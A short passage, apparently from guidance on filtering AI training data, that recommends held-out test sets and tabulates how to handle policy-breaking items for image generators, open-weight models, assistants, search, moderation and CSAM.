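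Whichever option a developer chooses, it should set aside some relabelled items and some unfiltered examples from real use before training starts, then test the finished model on both. A test set that has been through the training filter would hide the model's mistakes on the kinds of material the filter removes.

| Intended use | What to do with policy-breaking items | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
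| Image generator for the public | Delete sexual and graphic images | The generator may lose related acceptable subjects |
| Open-weight language model with a dangerous subject to avoid | Delete the subject, by token if possible | Someone with good data can retrain the model, or supply the facts in a prompt |
| Assistant that discusses sensitive subjects | Keep legal items with tags, or rewrite harmful text | The model learns some unwanted material |
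| Search or recommendation | Keep legal items with tags | Wrong tags hide acceptable items |
| Content moderation | Train a separate, private model on relabelled items | People have to look at the items, and the model needs regular updating |
| Any use, where the item is CSAM | Delete and report it, and leave detection models to organisations with legal authority | New images may escape detection |
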